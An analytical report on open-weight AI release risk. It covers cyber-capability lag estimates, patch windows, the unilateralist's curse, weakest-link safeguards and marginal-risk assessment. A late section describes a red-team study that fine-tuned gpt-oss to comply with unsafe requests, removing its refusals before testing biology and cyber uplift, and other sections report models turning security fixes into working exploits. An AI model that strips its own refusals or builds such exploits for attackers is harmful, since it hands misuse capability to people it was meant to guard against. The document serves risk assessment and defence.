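The first had 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a weakness in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen were suited to someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 to an apprentice, 19 to a practitioner and eight to an expert. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt.

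GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest cyber models even when new.

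UK AISI concluded that leading open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, and because a run can stall for two reasons. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may lose track of a long plan. Either would stop an unaided model, but the second might be easier for an attacker to fix, by supervising the model or giving it better software for keeping notes.

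The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although repetition helps little if every run stalls at the same point. Real costs may differ because the institute did not run the open-weight models through their developers' own services.

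The study has several stated limits:

- It covers only cyber ability, so its lag does not carry over to other harms.
- The testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so they probably underestimated them slightly.
- The simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model paid no penalty for setting off alerts.
- The results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

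The last limit matters most for a release decision. The study measured how long open-weight developers took to match models from late 2025 and early 2026, but a company deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how long they will take to match that one.

### Why other measurements give different lags

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and later GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) placed GLM-5.3 on a cyber version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI also tracks the lag in general ability. Lyptus Research produced another estimate from a study of 291 cyber tasks, reported by The Decoder.

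| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI (2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
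| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Lyptus Research, via The Decoder | Open models generally | Cyber, by length of task | 5.7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched models about two months old, whereas CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public, which a developer cannot easily train for. CAISI's estimate is the better guide to general ability, though it covers only the fields CAISI tested.

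CAISI combines the results much as an examiner might compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the model's chance of solving the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

CAISI fits these values to the test results and converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. To estimate the lag, CAISI compares the newer model's score with those of earlier American models. A single ability score can hide a strong model's weakness at the one task an attacker needs.

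The estimated lag also depends on how it is calculated. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of four months and an average of eight points on its index. It also found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points take nearly seven months. Both figures can be right because progress comes in jumps. When a much stronger closed model appears, the gap in points widens at once, but the date on which closed models first passed the open model's level stays the same. The four-month figure measures how much earlier closed models had reached the level that open models matched. The seven-month figure roughly estimates how long an open-weight developer would need to reach the newest level at the usual pace of improvement.

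The result also depends on the date you count from. Counting back seven months from GLM-5.3's announcement in August gives January 2026, but counting from Epoch's October publication gives March. A two-month difference is large when the whole lag is half a year.

The trend is also uncertain. In the British results, the cyber lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. But Epoch AI put the general lag at three months in October 2025, and by its measure open-weight models fell slightly further behind in the following months. Neither trend is a sound basis for a long-range forecast, since one strong release can change it.

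### Tests of newer open-weight models

The joint British and American test found Kimi K3 clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the best closed models. On average it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The testers also used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get towards a working attack using each of 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious result, while the best models did so for about 20 flaws. UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary and did not convert them into a gap in months.

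GLM-5.3 came closer to the closed models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had "now arrived", five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In a separate internal test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had solved none.

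Anthropic sells a competing model and has argued for caution about open weights, so it has an interest in this comparison. Rankings were also mixed in Z.ai's own tests, where GLM-5.3 beat the newer closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at exploiting them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Someone worried about attackers finding flaws would therefore put the date Z.ai caught up earlier than someone worried about complete attacks would.

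For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's comparison with its own unrestricted version shows what the data filtering achieved, but gives no lag behind closed models.

### What the lag is worth to defenders

The *preparation window* is the time defenders have before a restricted capability becomes available without comparable safeguards. It begins when defenders can start useful work, for instance when a company gives them early access to its model. Anthropic's partners used early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The window ends when an attacker can use a comparable model, which may be some time after another company has built one.

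Suppose that defenders repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months. After *T* months, the share still exposed is

*E* = (1/2)^(*T*/2).

If defenders have 10 months to repair systems before attackers get the capability, 3 per cent of systems remain exposed. With 7 months it is 9 per cent, and with 4 months 25 per cent. Among a million systems, shortening the window from 10 months to 4 raises the number exposed from about 31,000 to 250,000. Cutting the window from 7 months to 4 exposes more systems than cutting it from 10 to 7, because more systems are repaired in the earlier months.

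In practice, defenders need time to find a flaw and write a fix before anyone can install it, and some old equipment never receives one. The table shows how each problem changes the result, still assuming that repairs halve the number of vulnerable but repairable systems every two months.

| Window | Repairs start at once | Repairs start two months late | 10 per cent of systems are never repaired |
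|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 3% exposed | 6% exposed | 13% exposed |
| 7 months | 9% exposed | 18% exposed | 18% exposed |
| 4 months | 25% exposed | 50% exposed | 33% exposed |

These figures are illustrations, but there are some data on how fast companies patch. The median time to patch a critical flaw rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025, according to Verizon data in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). If the number of unpatched systems halved every 43 days, about 14 per cent would still be exposed after four months. That is probably optimistic, because the median doesn't measure how long the slower half takes.

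The calculation suggests that a supplier could reduce the damage by trying to lengthen the window or by helping defenders make repairs faster. If repairs halved the number of exposed systems every month, a four-month window would leave 6 per cent exposed, the same share as an eight-month window leaves at the slower pace.

### How a published fix can shorten the window

When defenders publish a security fix, they also show attackers where the flaw was. A model that could never have found the flaw itself may be able to work it out from the fix. Publication therefore lowers *r(t)*, the level of ability the task requires.

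GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox in Epoch's tests worked this way. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model up to 48 hours for each release, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Firefox ships updates every week. The window for these flaws was therefore days, despite the model's much longer lag in cyber capabilities overall.

The researchers spent more than $100,000 on preparation and early trials before they could attack each release for about $1,000, so a newcomer would face higher costs at first. A similar sum spent on Chrome produced no successful attack. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it, which should make such attacks harder.

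Closed models can do this work too. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. The problem also extends beyond laboratories. The security firm Dream told Axios that it had seen an attacker produce a working attack nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed, and then use it against government customers.

An assessor therefore needs to estimate the length of two windows. The months-long window applies to flaws that attackers cannot yet find for themselves. A second, much shorter window opens each time a fix is published and lasts until users install it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and delivering them faster. Early access still helps defenders, but if it produces thousands of fixes that users install slowly, those fixes may also help attackers find the flaws before users are protected.

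### Common errors in estimating the lag

Public scores leave out unreleased models. CAISI's comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, uses the most capable publicly released models. If a company has a stronger private model, the true gap between the leading developers is larger than the public one. A supplier can also think it is further ahead than it is, because a rival may have an equally capable model in testing. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by letting a government institute test unreleased models, as long as the institute can tell them whether a rival's model matches theirs.

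Weak *elicitation*, a poor effort to draw out what a model can do, is another source of error. In the Lyptus Research study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that would take a human expert 3.1 hours when it had a budget of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it had ten million. The study also found that the length of task models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress, more than most of the lags in the table.

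If testers give every model the same small budget, they may still rank the models correctly, but they will underestimate what a patient attacker can do and conclude that other suppliers matched the capability later than they did. For open-weight models, they should also test modified versions. When measuring ability, CAISI switched off the outer safeguards of the American closed models but left in place the refusals trained into all the models. Hosting faults can also lower a score, so CAISI checked its GLM-5.2 set-up by reproducing some of Z.ai's published results.

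Lags differ by capability, but people often use one average lag for every harm. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only four months behind on cyber. In an unrelated test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months, compared with its general average of four.

None of these studies measures the lag in biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it graded only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. A model can give a long, confident answer that would fail in a laboratory. Measuring how long open-weight models take to match closed ones in biology would require testing older closed models and newer open-weight ones on the same tasks, with experts judging accuracy. Until someone publishes such a comparison, a supplier should not assume that it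 has four or seven months before others can offer a biological capability.

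## Calculating how likely it is that at least one supplier releases it

If *n* suppliers could release a capability, and each independently has the same chance *p* of doing so, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Each supplier holds back with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* hold back is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one release is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the suppliers are fairly cautious and *p* is 10 per cent, the chance of a release is 10 per cent with one supplier, 41 per cent with five and 65 per cent with ten.

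For model weights, one release is enough, since nobody can recall the copies.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppliers may release something harmful even if all of them want what is best for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any one of several well-meaning parties can take an action alone, the action happens more often than is best. This *unilateralist's curse* resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's worth. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example in which a single team synthesised the horsepox virus's genome and published it, although other researchers might have refrained for fear of helping someone make a weapon.

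In the model, an action has a true value *V*, which nobody knows. Each party sees *V* + *d*, where *d* is its own random error, and acts if the sum is positive. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is below *x*, one party acts with probability

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*),

and at least one of *n* parties acts with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*n*.

Suppose a harmful action has a true value of −1 and the parties' errors in estimating it are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero in which about two-thirds of errors lie between −1 and 1. A party acts only if its error is above 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. At least one of five parties acts 58 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten 82 per cent. The parties are not reckless or biased, since their estimates are too low as often as they are too high, but the action happens if only the most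 optimistic of them decides to act.

Five parties can reduce their combined risk to the 16 per cent of a single party if each sets its threshold for acting above zero. Each may then have only about a 3.4 per cent chance of acting, because 1 − 0.966^5 is about 0.16. An estimate has that chance of being too high by more than 1.82, so if the true value is −1, each party must act only if its estimate is above about 0.82.

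Real parties don't know the true value, so they can't calculate their threshold this way. Bostrom and colleagues instead assume that true values also follow a standard normal distribution and find the threshold that gives the best average result. That threshold is 0.54 for two parties and 1 for four.

### Deliberation, voting and deference

A party can correct for the unilateralist's curse by imagining that everyone else has declined to act. Its decision matters only in that case, and the others' restraint would suggest that they had seen a reason to worry. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people can do the full calculation, so they also consider simpler remedies.

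The parties can share their evidence and reasoning, which removes much of the error. But deliberation is slow and may not end in agreement. If the dispute is about whether to release dangerous information, sharing that information may itself cause the harm.

Parties that still disagree can keep their own opinions but defer to the group when they act. They might follow existing laws, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

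National laws may only shift the problem from companies to countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a release is the most likely to allow it. A vote requires a decision about who can take part. If only those able to release the capability can vote, a company that stopped developing it because it seemed too dangerous is excluded, which makes a vote for release more likely. Excluding a party that intends to release the capability whatever the outcome may also be justified.

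The table compares these rules for five parties with the same standard normal errors.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful action (*V* = −1) happens | Chance that a good action (*V* = 1) happens |
|---|---|---|
| Each party acts on its own estimate | 58% | Over 99% |
| Each party demands an estimate above 0.82 | 16% | 99% |
| One chosen party decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| The parties average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

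Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, considers parties with the same values and the same chance of seeing any piece of evidence. He proves that the best rule they can all share is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no party can improve the expected result by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. If that rule is cautious, the parties have no reason to abandon it, even if they can't talk to one another.

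The best shared rule may involve chance. In an example from *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, each party sees a green light or a red light, and a green light is right 75 per cent of the time. Suppose there are fifteen parties, red lights are equally reliable, and the action is as likely to be good as harmful, with equal stakes. If every party that sees a green light acts, a harmful action happens 99 per cent of the time. The parties do best if each one that sees a green light acts with a probability of only about 15 per cent. This cuts the figure for harmful actions to 43 per cent, but good actions then happen only 82 per cent of the time.

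Armstrong adds that a party can change the random part of such a rule without changing the expected result, so parties have little reason to stick to the equilibrium. He also notes that giving parties different roles may work better. In the example with the lights, letting one chosen party decide would reduce harmful actions to 25 per cent and good ones to 75 per cent, with fewer mistakes overall.

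### How well the model fits real decisions

The figure of 58 per cent holds only if the developers' errors are independent. AI developers read the same research and use many of the same tests, so they probably share some mistakes. If half the variation in their estimates comes from a common error, the chance that at least one of five developers releases the capability falls to 41 per cent, and for ten developers it falls from 82 to 54 per cent. If they share the whole error, a release is no more likely with ten developers than with one. But a shared test that misses a risk may mislead every developer at once.

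The figure also doesn't apply to suppliers that learn from others' restraint. A company that knows several competitors have withheld a similar model has evidence that its own favourable view of releasing it may be wrong. Z.AI still published GLM-5.3 after Anthropic restricted Mythos. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Z.AI thought the danger was lower, valued openness more or wanted the commercial benefits.

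A more basic objection is that acting alone has often been good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. Thomas Austin's release of a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 led to a plague of them, but Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with access presumably would not have leaked them. They reply that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures, and that other pressures to conform may have held people back too much. In that case the unilateralist's curse would have helped by offsetting those pressures.

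The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that those pressures are still strong, so a general rule of conformity would slow progress. It accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, warrant particular caution. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, takes a middle position. He argues that existing institutions often catch individual mistakes. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials will test its safety. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three groups. That seems right for published weights, since a later check cannot undo the release.

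### When any one party can block a good action

Requiring everyone's consent before a release would almost eliminate the curse, but it would let the party with the most pessimistic estimate block a beneficial release. If five parties must all approve an action with a true value of 1, at least one will wrongly object 58 per cent of the time. With ten parties, the figure is 82 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The Missile Technology Control Regime has a similar weakness, because its 35 members must agree before they tighten its rules. If members judged independently, with errors like those in the example, they would block a good change almost every time. Their discussions beforehand help, but some members object out of national interest, not error.

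A single leading supplier could just as easily block an AI safety agreement that takes effect only when all of them sign. A well-meaning supplier that is the only one to object should ask why the others disagree, as should one that is alone in wanting to release.

### Companies and states that gain from release

The model changes when parties also care about themselves. Add a private gain *g* to each party's estimate, so that it acts when

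*V* + *d* + *g* > 0.

If the true value of release is −1 and each supplier privately gains 0.5 from it, each supplier releases the capability 31 per cent of the time, and at least one of five does so 84 per cent of the time. If only one of the five has a private stake, a gain of 1, the chance of a harmful release is 75 per cent, compared with 58 per cent when none has a stake.

Companies' private interests can also favour restriction. As Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out, controlled access protects subscription income, so a company may hold back a model that the public would be better off having. Publishing weights can attract users and undercut a competitor's paid product, while other people bear the cost of misuse. In his model a company maximises

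*π* − *χJ*,

where *π* is its profit, *J* is the harm and *χ* is the share of the harm that the company takes into account. A release that earns 10 and causes harm of 100 is worthwhile to the company if *χ* is below a tenth.

A company that takes precautions pays for them, but everyone shares the benefit. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) explains that this tempts both companies and states to rely on the efforts of others.

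States have their own reasons to encourage release. *Beyond the Binary* describes the French company Mistral presenting open weights as a way for France to gain sovereignty in AI. According to Commey, the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models, and China's action plan of the same year calls for cross-border open-source communities. Such national policies can raise *p* for many developers at once.

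Expectations about rivals can raise the probability of a release further. In the earlier arms example, with a profit of 10 and damage of 40, selling became worthwhile once the chance that a rival would sell passed 75 per cent. Four rivals, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of selling, bring that chance to about 76 per cent. If every supplier reasons this way, each one's willingness to release makes the others more willing. Competitors may also see restraint by others as an opportunity to be first, whereas a purely altruistic supplier would see it as a sign of danger. Sharing evidence can correct competitors' errors about the danger, but they would still profit from a release.

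### Release by anyone, or protection by the weakest supplier

Much misuse goes through hosted services, where the outcome depends on how good each supplier's safeguards are. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes *weakest-link* goods, where the smallest individual contribution sets the level that everyone gets, from *best-shot* goods, where the largest contribution does. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the weakest link with a city wall of uneven height, which protects the city only as well as its lowest point.

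For hosted AI, let *s* be the share of harmful requests that a supplier's safeguards stop. An attacker who can find and use any supplier faces the protection

*S*(*t*) = the smallest *s* among suppliers whose models can do task *t*.

Suppose three capable suppliers stop 95, 90 and 30 per cent of harmful requests. The attacker goes to the third, so protection is 30 per cent. Protection doubles if the third supplier improves to 60 per cent, but doesn't change if the first improves from 95 to 99 per cent. If the third supplier's model can't do the task, the attacker goes to the second, and protection is already 90 per cent. Real attackers may not know which supplier is weakest, and some don't bother to switch, so strong safeguards at the other suppliers still stop some misuse.

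Different harms call for different models:

| Harm or defence | What determines the outcome | Where effort helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers run published weights on their own machines | Whether anyone releases them | The likeliest publisher, before release |
| Someone publishes a dangerous biological design | Whether anyone releases it | Everyone who has the design |
| Attackers use hosted models for fraud or hacking | The weakest safeguards among capable suppliers | That weakest supplier |
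| Spammers need more computing capacity than one supplier will sell them | The combined capacity that suppliers let them use | Any large supplier |
| Defenders need to find a software flaw | The best search, if they share the result | The most capable finder |

A host with poor safeguards can raise protection again by improving them, but publishing a model's weights permanently lowers protection for every task the model can do.

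Hirshleifer's theory predicts the most free riding (relying on other people's contributions) for best-shot goods and the least for weakest-link goods, because nobody can make up for another party's shortfall in a weakest-link good. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly supported the theory.

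Varian's model is only mildly reassuring for AI, because the party with the lowest benefit relative to its costs sets the level of protection and the others have no reason to exceed it. A supplier that loses little from misuse could therefore keep protection low for everyone. When costs differ, adding parties tends to lower protection further, although adding identical parties makes no difference. Varian recommends a legal standard of due care, under which a party pays for a failure only if its effort fell short of the standard.

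### Choosing *p* and *n*

An assessor should first define the release and set a deadline, for example "someone publishes weights that can do task *t* within twelve months". The count *n* includes every party that could reach the required level by that date and publish the result. In August 2025, according to Zhang, OpenAI found that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had open-weight models with comparable results, so an assessor who counted only OpenAI would have missed at least two suppliers.

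The probability of a release depends on the number of independent decisions that could lead to one. Three companies that need permission from the same government may count as little more than one decision. A single company may count as more than one if an employee could leak the weights or a thief could steal them.

Suppliers rarely have the same chance of releasing, so it is better to estimate each one separately and calculate

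1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

If five suppliers have chances of 2, 2, 5, 10 and 60 per cent of releasing the capability, the chance that at least one releases it is 67 per cent. Using the average of about 16 per cent for all five would give 58 per cent. Without the supplier at 60 per cent, the result drops to 18 per cent, so the assessor should spend most of the available time on that supplier.

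Developers' past releases are a good starting point for this estimate. In the release records that Commey collected, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss had downloadable weights on the day they were announced. Kimi K3's weights followed 11 days after its announcement, and those of the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 took 264 days. Commey warns that five chosen cases cannot show how often developers publish. Past releases can also be a poor guide if the next model is different. Moonshot removed cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which shows that a developer can release a model while holding back some of its dangerous ability.

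Leaks, theft and deliberate publication can be combined as yearly rates. If the routes are independent and their rates are constant, Commey's model adds them to get a total rate *λ*, and the chance that at least one succeeds within *T* years is

1 − e^(−*λT*).

Suppose, for illustration, that publication has a rate of 0.5 a year, and leaks and theft have rates of 0.1 each. The total is 0.7, which gives a 30 per cent chance that at least one of these happens within six months and a 50 per cent chance within a year.

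The model leaves out events that affect every supplier together, such as a new law or a serious attack. An assessor can allow for them by calculating the chance of release under each scenario and averaging the results, weighted by how likely each scenario is. If *p* is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 18 per cent, and is the same for all ten suppliers, the chance that at least one releases the capability is 52 per cent. Putting the average *p* of 10 per cent into the formula gives 65 per cent.

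The next table shows how much the answer moves when the inputs are wrong.

| Chance per supplier | 5 suppliers | 10 suppliers | 20 suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *np*, the expected number of suppliers that release the capability, so doubling *n* has about the same effect as doubling *p*. Errors in estimating *np* matter most when it is near 1. If an assessor estimates *np* at 0.5, the chance of at least one release is about 39 per cent, but the true figure could be 22 or 63 per cent if the estimate is wrong by a factor of two. If *np* is 4, halving it only lowers the chance from 98 to 86 per cent.

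## Estimating how much misuse one more release adds

A release's *marginal risk* is the risk it adds to what attackers could already do without it. A company that expects a rival to release a dangerous capability may think its own release would add little, but that depends on what attackers already have. A mediocre model released when attackers have nothing can add more risk than a powerful model released when they already have one as good.

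An assessor can estimate marginal risk in four steps.

1. Name the attacker and the task. "AI-enabled crime" is too broad to test. Whether someone without security training could take over a small company's network is specific enough.
2. Establish the best option this attacker already has. It could be another model, a search engine, a tool that criminals sell or a hired expert. A stronger model that refuses the request counts only as far as the attacker can get round the refusals.
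3. Measure the gain over that option. In an *uplift study*, one group attempts the task, or a harmless task that needs the same skills, with the new model, and a similar group attempts it with the existing option.
4. Count the attackers who would switch. A better model adds no misuse if attackers can't afford to run it or are content with the one they have.

Suppose *N* attackers want to do the task and a share *s* of them would switch to the new model. If switching raises their chance of success from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and each success causes an average harm *L*, the marginal risk is

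*N* × *s* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L*.

If 200 of the 1,000 people who want to commit a certain fraud switch to the new model, and switching raises their chance of success from 2 to 5 per cent, the release adds six successful frauds. At $10,000 each, the added harm is $60,000. Different kinds of attacker need separate calculations. A single skilled team whose chance of causing a $1 billion loss rises by one in a thousand adds $1 million of expected harm, far more than the fraudsters do. People who would never have tried without the new model also need a separate calculation, with a *p*₀ of zero.

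### How the method developed

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) adapted threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to plan defences, to assess the risk a release adds. Their method has six steps: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, judge how easily society could defend against it, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. Defences matter to the estimate because a spam filter, for example, may catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it.

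Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different harm, and found that six had left steps out. On their own, those six could not show that open-weight models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong. Kapoor and colleagues then applied all six steps to two harms and reached opposite results.

| | Finding flaws in software | Making sexual images of real people without their consent |
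|---|---|---|
| Existing risk | Attackers already had automated tools | People already used photo editors and face-swapping software |
| Existing defences | Defenders can use the same tools and pay people who report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open-weight models | Users had adapted open models to depict particular people, with real victims |
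| New defences | Promising, including AI tools for defenders | Difficult, though action against specially adapted models could help |
| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The software column is now out of date. Attackers have since run whole campaigns on DeepSeek's models, and GLM-5.3 has turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. An assessment of marginal risk applies to the time it was made, so reusing it for a later model requires checking whether attackers, defences and alternatives have changed.

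That July, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gave a stricter definition in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the President. It counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if the risk was greater than that from closed models, greater than that from other technology, including smaller models, and additional to that from weights already public. The agency concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions on open weights nor ruled them out for the future.

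NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof that a model is dangerous may arrive only after its release. A developer can avoid this problem by testing its own model before releasing it, as OpenAI did in 2025.

### An example with two suppliers

Suppose 100 attackers attempt the same harmful task every month. If supplier A's model had no safeguards, 8 of them would succeed with it, but only 2 can get past its safeguards. Supplier B then releases a weaker model with no safeguards, and 5 of the attackers can succeed with it. Assume for now that every attacker uses whichever model works, and that those 5 include the 2 who can get past A's safeguards.

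| Successful attackers each month | A has no safeguards | A has its present safeguards | A stops everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is available | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| A and B are both available | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Added by B's release | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Before B's release, A's safeguards prevent 6 successes a month. Afterwards they prevent only 3, because 3 of the attackers they stop succeed with B instead. Tightening A's safeguards further would now prevent no additional successes, since anyone A newly stopped would go to B. But if A dropped its safeguards, successes would rise from 5 to 8 a month. In this example, a rival's release gives A good reason to spend its next safety budget elsewhere, but not to remove the safeguards it has.

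B's marginal risk also depends on A's safeguards. If A has none, B can truthfully say that its release adds nothing, and the better A's safeguards are, the more risk B's release appears to add. An assessor should therefore state what safeguards the other suppliers have and how well they work.

The example changes if some attackers don't bother to switch. Suppose only half of those who would need B actually go to it. Then 3.5 attackers succeed in an average month, and A's safeguards prevent 4.5 successes. Tightening them is worth something again, because if A stopped the last 2 attackers, only one would move to B. In general, when a share *s* switches, stopping those last 2 prevents

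2 × (1 − *s*)

successes. Tightening may also help if different people can use each model. The 2 attackers who get past A's safeguards might be good at deceiving a model but lack the hardware to run B. In that case 7 attackers succeed in total, and stopping those 2 would bring the figure down to 5.

Even if a third supplier, C, will publish an equivalent model four months after B does, B's release still adds 3 successes a month until then, or 12 in all. An attacker can also split a task between suppliers, so a new model may add more in combination with existing ones than it does when tested alone.

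### OpenAI's tests before it published gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before it published the models' weights in August 2025. The first was whether attackers could retrain the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. This question concerns total risk, because a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, whatever other models can do. The second question concerns marginal risk, because it asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

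Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of an attacker in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team with a strong training system, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without much loss of general ability. For biology, they then trained it further to use a web browser and answer specialist questions, including a set about finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 practice problems from hacking competitions.

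The biology training worked, though partly because the model had stopped refusing. On OpenAI's four main biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat the company's closed model o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. Its results against other open-weight models varied:

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that manuals leave out | About level with Kimi K2 |
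| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | No clear difference from DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures that biologists had used themselves | Clearly ahead, as was gpt-oss before retraining |

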